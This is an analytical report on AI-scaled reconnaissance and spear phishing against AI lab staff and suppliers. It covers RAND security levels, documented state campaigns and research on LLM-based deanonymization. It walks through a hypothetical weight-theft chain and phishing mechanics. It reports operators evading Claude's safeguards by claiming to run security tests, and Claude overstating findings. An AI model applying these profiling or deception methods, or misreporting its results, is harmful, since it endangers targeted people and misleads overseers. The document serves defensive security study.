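# AI-Scaled Reconnaissance and Social Engineering Against AI Lab Staff and Suppliers

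## What does it mean to attack an AI lab through its people?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. Attacking one through its people means getting someone who already has access (an employee, a contractor, a technician at an outside firm) to give some of it away, usually without noticing. This is called social engineering, which means deceiving a person into handing over access or taking an action. Attackers first carry out reconnaissance, in which they collect information about the target, here mostly from public sources.

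Spies and criminals have long used reconnaissance and social engineering. But language models can now do much of the reading and writing this work requires, and AI labs now hold things that a government might spend years trying to get. The attackers who matter most here are state operators, meaning hackers or teams who work for a government or take its direction.

### What there is to steal, and who can reach it

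The obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can remove the model's safeguards and run it without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, gives the reported cost of training as $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the cost of running a model as less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

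Training methods are also worth stealing. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with the chips and engineers to apply a stolen method can use it to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them a single model that is ready to use. Knowing what a lab will train next or which experiments failed is presumably valuable too, though it is hard to say how valuable.

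Model weights and research methods differ enormously in size. Weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, which makes them unusually defensible according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. A method can fit in a few lines of code or a remark at a party. This difference matters a great deal to an attacker who works through people, because a researcher's mailbox may well contain a valuable method but will hardly ever contain the weights. If the method is there, the attacker has stolen it as soon as they can read the mail.

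Many people can reach some part of this. Researchers and engineers need the methods to do their jobs, and some of them work with the weights directly. IT staff look after accounts and machines. Executives see the plans. Contractors often work inside the same systems as employees, and suppliers (any outside firm or person whose access, software or staff the lab relies on) may hold the lab's data or maintain code that it runs. RAND also worries that a few staff in operations or the legal department, whom an outsider might not think of, may have emergency access that bypasses most of the defences, and that some of those departments are not very technical.

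RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impossible, or not worth the lost work.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an intelligence service wants the weights of a lab with two thousand staff. Service, lab and staff are all invented.

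The service first has to choose a person. Impersonators often target people whose job or access lets them do what the attacker needs, according to MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026), part of a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. So the service has to work out who does what at the lab from papers, talks, professional profiles and job adverts. Labour limits this work, because an analyst can cover a few dozen people but would need a long time to cover two thousand. This is the limit that a language model could most clearly loosen, because it can sort public text about many people with little human effort. But it can't read what nobody has published, and the lab presumably doesn't publish a list of who has access to the weights.

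Suppose the service chooses an engineer who keeps training runs going and who spoke at a conference last month. It then learns whom she works with, which tools she complains about, and how people in her field write to each other. Labour limits this research too, and so does language, since the analyst may read English slowly and know little about machine learning, but a model helps with both.

The service then contacts the engineer, and might pose as a recruiter, a colleague or a user with a bug report. Tailoring a message to one recipient in this way is called spear phishing, whereas ordinary phishing sends much the same message to many people. Credibility limits the attacker at this stage. Clumsy English used to give many such messages away, but a model writes fluently, uses the right jargon and can keep a correspondence going for weeks. However well the message is written, it also has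 to come from a plausible address, and the engineer can ring the colleague who supposedly wrote it. That check can fail if the attacker is able to fake the colleague's voice with a deepfake (synthetic audio or video that imitates a real person).

AI researchers may be easier to approach than most people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that they work in a culture of openness, that conferences make it normal for strangers to ask technical questions, and that people who work from home can't check in person whether a colleague really sent an email.

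A language model's contribution at this point is easy to overrate. RAND notes that spear phishing took very little effort per target even before language models, though it also says that models were already automating it in 2024. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* reports that hackers who targeted people tied to a US AI organisation in May 2024 emailed fewer than ten of them, from a free account. An intelligence service can write ten good emails without a model. It might want a model to write two thousand different ones, but then two thousand people could report something odd, and one report can be enough to alert the security team.

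If the engineer believes the message, she might type her password into a fake page, approve a session that the attacker started, or open a file that installs a program. The attacker then has initial access, the first foothold in the organisation's accounts or machines. Whether deception gets this far depends partly on technology. Slightly more advanced tricks can defeat the common kinds of multifactor authentication (a password plus, say, a code from a phone), but phishing-resistant authentication uses a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine site. A well-written message can't make the key work on a fake site, though it may still persuade the engineer to let the attacker in another way.

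An attacker who takes over an engineer's account gets only that engineer's access rights. The engineer may be able to start a training run but not read the file it produces. The attacker then searches her mail and documents to find out who has more access, and either looks for a flaw that would raise the account's rights or writes to the next person, this time from a colleague's real account. A model could speed up the reading, write the internal messages and help look for flaws, but it does not itself grant any access rights. If copying the weights requires a second person's approval, the attacker has to deceive that person too or find a way around the rule.

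Someone with permission to read the weights still has to get them out of the building. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send over a line that carries one gigabit per second. If the hardware caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the copying takes more than eighteen days, and the attacker must stay unnoticed throughout. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) pursues this idea and aims to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

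Deceiving one employee is the first step in stealing a model's weights, and the attacker still has much left to do. Stealing a method short enough to fit in an email can take much less work after that first step.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* is still the framework that many people use to discuss attacks on AI labs. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, the labs and elsewhere, and listed 38 ways to get at weights, grouped into nine categories. Social engineering is listed under "Compromising Existing Credentials", along with cracking passwords, finding exposed ones, and using a little illegitimate access to get more. Bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate are in a separate category, "Human Intelligence", and suppliers with access to information come under supply chain attacks. An operation against a lab's people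 could easily use methods from all three categories.

RAND then graded attackers by the size of operation they can mount and defined a security level for each grade. The last column below lists some measures relevant to a deceived employee. Each level includes the measures of the levels before it.

| Grade and typical attacker | Rough size of one operation | Matching level: some of what it adds |
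|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Hardware security keys for sensitive access, weights only on servers |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far fewer resources | Fewer people with access, approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying |
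| 4. Leading state groups, standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
| 5. The most capable states, top priorities | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Weights on an isolated network (except in production use), supervised access, eight independent layers |

RAND says each level would "likely" stop most attacks of the matching grade, but says only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet reach level 5.

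The defences at the table's first two levels are mostly meant to keep strangers out. From level 3 on, they must be designed on the assumption that somebody hostile is already inside, because the lab's machines treat an attacker who holds the engineer's account as the engineer. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who masquerade as insiders.

The grades also suggest who gains most from a language model. They measure people, time and money, and a model substitutes for people. A lone hacker who uses one to profile a whole company may be doing work that used to take a team. A state service with a hundred staff and a year to spend already had the team, so it is more likely to gain breadth, by trying everyone instead of a chosen few or going after ten labs at once. This is an inference from the definitions, and RAND did not test it. RAND also warned that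 its scores described feasibility at the time and that some might change substantially.

The scores were a rough average of what experts thought feasible. RAND's experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some believed that the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are useful as a shared vocabulary but shouldn't be treated as precise measurements.

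People have kept building on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy, which bases its security measures on the RAND report but promises them only "if and when" the developer's models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and another on level 5.

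For level 5, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Only signed code runs there, critical operations need two people, and a physical cap on bandwidth is supposed to prevent the theft even if everything else fails. Our engineer's ordinary email account would have no network path to the weights. The goal is for labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, but the draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough.

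The update on training methods matters more for attacks on people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopted the 38 attack methods and added six, including drawing a researcher out in friendly conversation and learning from former employees. The experts they consulted rated social engineering as feasible even for amateurs (grade 1), because it succeeds mainly through the defender's human and procedural failures. If that is right, getting a foothold somewhere in a lab was never the hard part for a state, so a tool that makes it even easier changes less than one might think.

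Whether it changes anything then depends on the later steps, and the evidence about those is not reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that security varies across the industry and may not suffice against sophisticated attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 Financial Times report, which cited two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3. Level 3 is defined as security that stops criminals and insiders but does not reliably stop states. The evidence for these ratings is thin, because it comes second-hand from anonymous sources.

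Two questions remain. The first is the uplift at the start of the chain, or how much more often the same attacker gets a first foothold with AI than without it. The second is how far that foothold gets them. If a lab's inner defences would stop a state operator who holds an engineer's account, easier footholds mostly mean more work for the security team. Otherwise, each extra foothold gives the attacker another chance to steal the model weights.

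## What have state operators done so far?

State operators have targeted people in and around AI labs, and they have used language models to find and deceive targets. They may well be using AI to break into AI labs, but the published cases don't show it. There is little sign of AI in the known approaches to people who work in AI, and the best evidence of its use comes from attacks on ministries, embassies and arms makers.

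### The emails to OpenAI staff

In May 2024, somebody who claimed to be a ChatGPT user emailed a few OpenAI employees and asked for help with a problem. Opening the attachment would have displayed a document full of plausible ChatGPT error messages and, in the background, installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets an attacker run commands on a machine, take screenshots and copy files. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) is named after the group behind the emails, which OpenAI suspects is based in China. The pretext was sensible because a company with a public product can't easily tell its staff to ignore users who report bugs.

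The US email security company Proofpoint and OpenAI published separate accounts of the same campaign, which Axios also covered. Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, published in May 2024, described an attack on fewer than ten people, all with an apparent connection to one leading US AI organisation that Proofpoint did not name. OpenAI's account followed in October. The two accounts match on the month of the attack, the malware and the name of the attached file. Both companies also use the name SweetSpecter, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email.

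The attack seems to have failed. OpenAI learned of it from a tip, contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted, and found that its filters had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. But the group also wrote to personal accounts, which a company's filters presumably don't cover. OpenAI says the attempts failed without explaining what happened to those messages.

The link to a government is plausible but not firm. SugarGh0st is a variant of an older program that Chinese-speaking attackers typically use, and Proofpoint found traces of Chinese in the group's earlier campaigns. Proofpoint had no further evidence for the attribution and could not tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence. It thought the group was probably after non-public information about generative AI, partly because the sender wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel".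 Fiegerman (2024) notes in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that China's government has repeatedly denied US allegations of hacking.

OpenAI was unusually well placed to check whether the group used AI, because it was both the target and the developer of the model. It found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the attackers. OpenAI lists a dozen kinds of request from these accounts, ten of which concern software flaws or scripts. The other two concern deceiving people. The users asked which themes and attachment names would work on government employees, and they asked for variations on a recruitment message they had already written. Neither request matches the email about ChatGPT errors, so there is no evidence that a model helped write it.

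OpenAI concluded that its models had given the group nothing it couldn't have got from public resources. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the group's requests mostly support it. Finding the recipients may not have taken much work either, since Proofpoint observed that almost all the addresses in the group's known campaigns appeared to be public.

### The people labs talk to

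Two years later, another group targeted AI policy experts. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls the group TA419 and describes it as China-aligned. From 8 July 2026, its hackers wrote to people at US think tanks, universities and law firms, posing as a former senior White House science official and later as a well-known economist. They invited recipients to join a nonexistent AI policy committee or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on export controls. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story, reports fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations.

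The same group had already posed as a senior Anthropic employee in February. Its message asked a think tank analyst for feedback on the US military's use of Anthropic's model Claude, a very controversial subject at the time, according to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026). The published accounts don't mention any message to a lab's own staff.

TA419 was more patient than SweetSpecter. Its first email contained only an invitation, with no link or attachment, and only people who replied got a link. The link led to a fake Microsoft page set up for relay phishing, in which the page passes whatever the victim types to the real site. When the victim enters the right password and the code from their phone, Microsoft accepts both, and the attacker captures the session token, the data that keeps a user signed in. Mascellino (2026) reports in *China-Linked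 Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that the hackers had added their own component to follow each victim's progress through the sign-in. The component also ticked the box that keeps the user signed in, so that the stolen session would last longer.

SweetSpecter's first email carried malware, which a filter could detect. An invitation to join a committee contains little that a filter can detect, so more depends on the recipient. Reuters found one recipient, a former White House official who now heads a university centre. He thought the email "felt slightly, nebulously off", checked with other people in the field, and realised that the sender was an impostor. Nobody has published how the other recipients responded, and Otto notes that Proofpoint did not state whether the hackers got into any accounts.

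None of these three news accounts reports that TA419 used a language model. This is weak evidence either way, because a competent English email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The attribution to China is again indirect. Proofpoint based it on the group's malware, infrastructure and choice of targets, and did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government.

Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested an interest in US policymaking "rather than technology theft alone", so TA419 is weak evidence about attempts to steal model weights. It may still matter to the labs, because people who work on AI policy often correspond with AI company staff. A hacker who takes over a policy expert's account can read those conversations and then write to a lab employee as somebody the employee knows, from that person's real address. No one has reported that TA419 did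 this, but it would be an obvious next step.

SweetSpecter's 2024 campaign and TA419's July 2026 campaign each went after fewer than ten people, although models improved greatly between them. If states had only lacked the labour to write emails, the later campaign would probably have been much bigger. The hackers seem to have known whom they wanted to target and preferred not to be noticed.

### Insiders and a hidden recorder

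An engineer who works at a lab can steal its secrets without phishing anyone. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets to benefit Chinese companies, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

In October 2026, in a case that is still unproven, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) relays the details from the prosecutors' press release. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter, and that OpenAI staff found it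 about two days later. They also allege that he used a productivity tool beforehand to look up the company's meeting rooms and calendars, and they cite chatbot prompts about building a recorder. If this is true, he did his reconnaissance as an insider and could find far more than an outsider could.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, recounts that prosecutors alleged a link to a state in the argument over bail, claiming that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting the engineer for a job on a Saudi AI project. But he is charged with eavesdropping, not spying for a government. His lawyer argued in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that this wrongly presumed their investigation was complete. The judge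 allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), and he is presumed innocent. The case shows that a lab has to consider the security of its meeting rooms as well as its email, but for now it can't be counted as an operation by Saudi Arabia.

### How a Russian operation used Claude

There is much better evidence of AI use in operations against targets other than AI labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude for much of its work. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. The US and British governments regard Midnight Blizzard as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

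Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, but Anthropic names no AI lab. The count covers planning and reconnaissance as well as live operations, so the organisations were not necessarily breached. The count also seems imprecise, because Anthropic reports in the same account that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

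The group used AI at every stage.

| Stage | What the operators used AI for | What Anthropic reports they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Identifying email and remote-access systems, collecting public information, building lists of people to phish | Scans of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations |
| Preparation | Finding and registering web domains, setting up servers, rebuilding malware that security products had detected | Tools ready for use on disposable servers |
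| Initial access | Sending phishing emails, watching for victims, running some commands on their systems | Mail records from at least eight organisations, through one phishing platform |
| Collection | Extracting and sorting stolen data | Hundreds of gigabytes of data |
| Keeping access | Registering the operators' own devices with the victim organisation | No figure |

The operators got in mainly through device code phishing, in which the attacker starts a session and tricks a person into approving it on the genuine sign-in page. They had built workflows in which Claude carried out one step after another, and they intervened mainly to refine its instructions. In most of the hacking cases in its report, Anthropic found that humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

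Anthropic stresses the malware workflow most. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's tools and, if so, modified and rebuilt them until nothing detected them. Normally a new detection rule takes up the attacker's time, because someone has to write a new tool. Anthropic argues that AI shifts this burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". A lab would be unwise to rely on recognising known malware against such a group. But the group's main way in used a legitimate sign-in page, where the malware workflow doesn't help the attacker much.

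The drone companies are the most worrying victims for an AI lab. The operators copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. They also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, which revealed the product's architecture, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. This is about the closest public case to the theft of a lab's research methods, because a state operator that used AI obtained a private company's technical secrets, partly by reading its mail.

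It is less informative about the theft of model weights. Hundreds of gigabytes is a lot of data, and not vastly less than the two-terabyte file in the earlier example. But the operators collected it from many victims, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that any of them had capped outgoing traffic or required a second person to approve a copy. The drone makers' experience therefore doesn't show whether such measures would have worked.

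The group also targeted hotel guests by compromising at least three vendors that run guest WiFi for hotels and using their systems to offer malware to guests who connected. It then combined the hotels' guest records with data from the guests' own devices to choose whom to pursue further, and was particularly interested in people connected to Ukraine. AI researchers stay in hotels when they travel to conferences, so the same method would presumably work on them, although it is an attack through a supplier as much as through a person.

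### How much did Claude add?

Anthropic says it assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, but for GTG-20006 it gives no figures comparing the group's work with and without AI on any of these. It also doesn't report how many phishing emails the group sent or what share of recipients fell for them, so readers can't tell whether Claude made the deception more successful or only saved the operators some work.

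Midnight Blizzard was already extremely capable, which makes it harder to tell what Claude added. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that the group had guessed the password of an old test account and gone on to read the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders. The group would probably have got into some Ukrainian mailboxes without Claude. The evidence is thin, but the description suggests that AI broadened the group's operations more than it gave the group new abilities.

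The operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce its ability to do such harmful work. That may be why the operators didn't use it, but they may also have found the other models good enough. In either case, GTG-20006 shows what a state could do without Anthropic's strongest models, not the most a state could do.

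### Other states, other models

Anthropic had described a more autonomous operation in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The operators got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm running legitimate tests.

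GTG-1002, often cited as proof that AI can now run a whole espionage campaign, has less to do with phishing than GTG-20006 does. Claude mostly mapped systems, looked for technical flaws, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data, rather than deceiving employees. It sometimes overstated its findings or produced credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Bad credentials also make an attack easier to detect, because defenders might notice the failed sign-ins.

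By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that this way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also warned that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it looks. A lab that catches a skilful intruder may therefore find it harder to tell whether a government is responsible.

Google's evidence relates more directly to social engineering. Its threat intelligence group reported in February 2026 that APT42, an Iranian state group, had used Google's Gemini models to search for official email addresses and research organisations that could provide a believable pretext for contact. APT42 also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that might draw the person into conversation. UNC2970, a North Korean group, used Gemini to profile valuable targets and map technical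 jobs and salaries at security and defence companies. An attacker posing as a recruiter to a lab's engineers would need this kind of information.

Google still concluded that state groups had not achieved a breakthrough that changed the overall threat, and its examples are compatible with that conclusion. APT42 was impersonating people and building rapport long before Gemini existed, and a model that suggests a persona saves the group an hour or an afternoon. Google's examples don't show whether the suggested persona works better than one an experienced officer would have invented.

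OpenAI (2025) reports a rare direct link between a ChatGPT user and a sender of phishing emails. The company banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT to support phishing and scripting. It said at least one was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The users wrote in Chinese, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor sector, which AI developers depend on for chips. OpenAI described the activity as consistent with the needs of Chinese intelligence, but did not say that the Chinese government ordered it.

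### Who is in a position to notice

The gap between the attacks on people who work in AI and the documented use of AI by attackers probably exists partly because each company sees only part of an operation. Proofpoint can see an email that reaches one of its customers, but not how the sender wrote it. Anthropic can see what a user asks Claude to write, but it may never learn who received the message or whether they believed it. SweetSpecter is an exception because OpenAI was both the target and the developer of the AI, though it still needed an outside tip. If TA419 had used a model to draft its invitations, Proofpoint would have had no reliable way to know.

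Developers also see only activity on their own services. An operator can download an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, and run it on a private server without leaving the model's developer any record. A careful intelligence service has good reason to do that, so the published cases may overrepresent operators who were careless or didn't mind the risk of a ban. That makes it a little surprising that a group linked to Midnight Blizzard used Claude. Perhaps the commercial model was so much better or more convenient that the group accepted the risk of being detected.

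Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones it found, not as typical misuse. They are good evidence of what is possible, but not of how common it is. The companies also have interests of their own. Proofpoint sells protection against phishing, while AI developers want to show that they catch abuse and that their models aren't to blame for it.

The biggest gap in the public record is successful operations. A lab can disclose an attack that its filters blocked without much embarrassment, but it has strong reasons to keep quiet about a stolen research method, and it may not know about the theft. Even failed or inconclusive operations can take a long time to become public. Mascellino describes Proofpoint's October 2026 report as the first public one on TA419, which had been active since at least April 2025. The lack of a confirmed state break-in through a lab's employees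 is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

The lack of public reports is somewhat better evidence about mass campaigns, because any recipient could report one. These accounts describe no such campaign against a lab. A state might have tried one and been quietly blocked, but the approaches that became public went to a few carefully chosen people.

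## How can a language model map a workforce from public information?

State operators who write to fewer than ten people have to choose them well, so they need a map of the lab's workforce that shows who works there, what each person does, whom they work with and who probably has useful access. Much of the raw material is public but scattered over thousands of pages. A language model can read those pages and combine the relevant details for a few dollars per person or less. The Russian operators who used Claude already had it help build lists of people to phish.

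### What an AI lab's staff leave in public

AI labs make more information about their staff public than most companies with secrets of similar value, because they grew out of academic research and compete to hire people who want public credit for their work.

| Trace | What an outsider can learn | What it omits or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Author lists on papers and model reports | Names, topics, who worked together, sometimes which team | People who run systems and rarely publish; authors who have left |
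| Public code repositories | Who wrote which part of a tool, and when | Code that the lab keeps private |
| Professional profiles | Job title, past employers, start date | Titles are vague, and people update them late |
| Talks and recordings | Current interests, manner of speaking, travel | Staff who don't speak in public |
| Job advertisements | Which teams exist and which tools they use | Who got the job |
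| Supplier announcements | Which outside firms the lab relies on | How much access those firms have |

University pages add information about staff who came from academia or still have a post there. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026), which is about protecting senior people from targeted phishing, includes a template for profiling academic staff. The template covers grants, invited talks, committee and reviewing work, social media accounts, and usual communication channels.

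Some staff leave far more of these traces than others. A researcher with thirty papers and a popular blog is easy to describe, while a technician who looks after the storage servers may have only a two-line professional profile, so headcount is a rough guide to how exposed a lab is.

### Collecting the names

Software has been able to download web pages for decades, but getting usable information out of them was slow. Every site has its own layout, so somebody had to write a tool for each one or read the pages. A language model can read any layout, choose which links to follow, and stop when it has found the requested information.

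In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) took about 23 minutes on average to gather the information for one profile by hand, though they timed only four. At that rate, one analyst would need about 780 hours, or nearly twenty working weeks, to cover the invented lab with two thousand staff. That is tedious but feasible for an intelligence service, since ten analysts could finish in two weeks. With a model, the service could also redo the map every month.

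In 2024, Kim, Song and colleagues tested how much AI agents could find out about an organisation's staff from its name alone (*When LLMs Go Online*, 2025). They asked the agents to list the computer science professors at each of ten leading universities and then find their contact details. The agents could search the web and follow links. One running on GPT-4o correctly named 570 professors, and one running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly named 612. The GPT-4o agent found email addresses for 95.9 per cent of the professors it named and phone numbers for 71.4 per cent. On average, each task took it less than ten seconds and cost about two cents.

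The contact figures somewhat overstate what an attacker could use. The agents had five attempts at each person's details, and Kim and colleagues counted a success if any attempt matched what was online. An attacker with five different phone numbers wouldn't know which was correct. University departments also tend to publish staff directories, whereas a lab may not.

The same researchers ran a second test, closer to a lab's situation. They gave the agents a professor's web page and asked for the students in the professor's group, whose names might be a few clicks away or missing. More than nine in ten of the names the Claude agent returned were correct, and it found about nine in ten of the students listed. It found much less information beyond names, because students often had no personal page or disclosed little on it.

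### Deciding which traces belong to the same person

A name on a paper, a handle on a code repository and an anonymous forum account may belong to the same person or to different people. Working this out by hand takes time and judgement, so investigators used to do it only for valuable targets. Linking the accounts matters to a spy because people often write more freely under a pseudonym, including about their employer.

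For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues collected 338 accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose owners had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of what was left and had it search the web for each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 per cent), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and declined to guess in most of the others.

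Each search cost between $1 and $4. At $4 per person, searching for everyone at a lab with ten thousand staff would cost $40,000. RAND assumes that a leading state group can spend up to $10 million on one standard operation, so the exact size of a lab's workforce makes little difference to whether a state can afford to map it.

Someone mapping a lab would more often start with a known employee and look for that person's pseudonymous account. Lermen and colleagues tested this too, with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model first summarised what each account revealed about its owner. The researchers then converted the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and selected the hundred accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. A cheap model picked the most likely match, or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave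 it a confidence score.

When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 per cent of accepted matches were correct, the full method still found 45.1 per cent of the accounts, compared with 4.4 per cent for the similarity search alone and 0.1 per cent for an older statistical method. So most of the gain came from having a model compare candidates and weigh the evidence, which used to require an investigator.

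*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller advantage for AI agents on an older problem, identifying people from anonymised Netflix film ratings. With the sparsest data, the agents recovered 79.2 per cent of the identities, against 56.0 per cent for a classical method. In a separate benchmark, agents sometimes identified people during a harmless task without anyone asking them to. This makes it harder for AI developers to catch this kind of misuse by looking for suspicious requests.

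Scientists may be especially easy to recognise because their projects are distinctive. Anthropic released interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, partly redacted to protect them. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 interviews to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues later tried 33 interviews and believe they identified nine of the scientists, though nobody can fully verify those matches. An AI researcher who describes a project on a forum without naming it risks being identified the same way once the paper comes out.

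These rates would probably be lower for ordinary pseudonymous accounts. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be easier to find even after the identifiers are removed. In a harder test, they matched Reddit users across different film communities using only what the users had written about films. At 90 per cent precision (the share of claimed matches that are right), they found 3.1 per cent of users who had discussed one film in both communities and 48.1 per cent of those who had discussed ten or more. But the models in these tests are about a year old, and making the same model reason for longer raised the success rate, so a current model would probably do better.

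There is also a statistical problem that gets worse when the attacker covers a whole workforce, because most employees may have no account on the forum at all. Lermen and colleagues express the precision of an attack as

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of people who really have an account to find, T is the share of those whom the attack matches correctly, M is the share of those whom it matches to the wrong account, and F is the share of people without an account to whom it assigns one anyway.

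Suppose 200 of the invented lab's 2,000 staff use the forum, so π is 0.1. If T is 50 per cent, M is 2 per cent and F is 5 per cent, the attack finds 100 correct accounts. It also finds 4 wrong accounts for staff who use the forum and 90 for staff who don't. Nearly half of the matched accounts therefore belong to someone else, even though both error rates are small.

The attacker can demand more confidence and accept fewer matches, since a few might be enough if they need only one talkative engineer. In an experiment with Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9 per cent of those who did, with 90 per cent of the matches it reported being correct.

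### Working out what a person does and cares about

Ordinary text reveals a lot that its author never meant to disclose. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles, asking them to infer eight attributes, including location, age, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time overall, 86.2 per cent for location and 71.6 per cent for occupation. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time. They had worked out the correct answers by reading the profiles, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with careful human readers. GPT-4 is now very old,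 so these figures are a lower bound for current models.

A lab employee's professional profile usually lists their occupation, so an attacker probably gains more from inferring their interests, plans and frustrations, which suggest a reason to get in touch. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) studied how much of this a model can infer from a small amount of social media, using up to twenty recent posts from each of 200 sampled public Instagram accounts. Later posts added less and less, and the paper concluded that ten to fifteen were enough to build a usable profile.

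Five models then used these profiles to write 17,916 phishing emails. The researchers sent none of them and instead recruited 70 US adults to rate a sample. One group rated AI-written emails, the other rated real phishing emails, and both rated some genuine office emails. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI-written emails scored 2.75 for suspiciousness and the real phishing emails scored 4.44. The group that saw the AI-written emails rated the genuine ones as more suspicious, at 3.11.

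This is weaker evidence of successful deception than it appears, because the raters weren't the people the emails had been written for and couldn't tell whether the details were true. They may have been convinced by an invented colleague whom the target would know didn't exist. A typical profile contained eight or nine distinct names of people, places, organisations and the like, while the emails contained between 17 and 50, most of them invented. Usually only one or two details specific to the target made it into an email.

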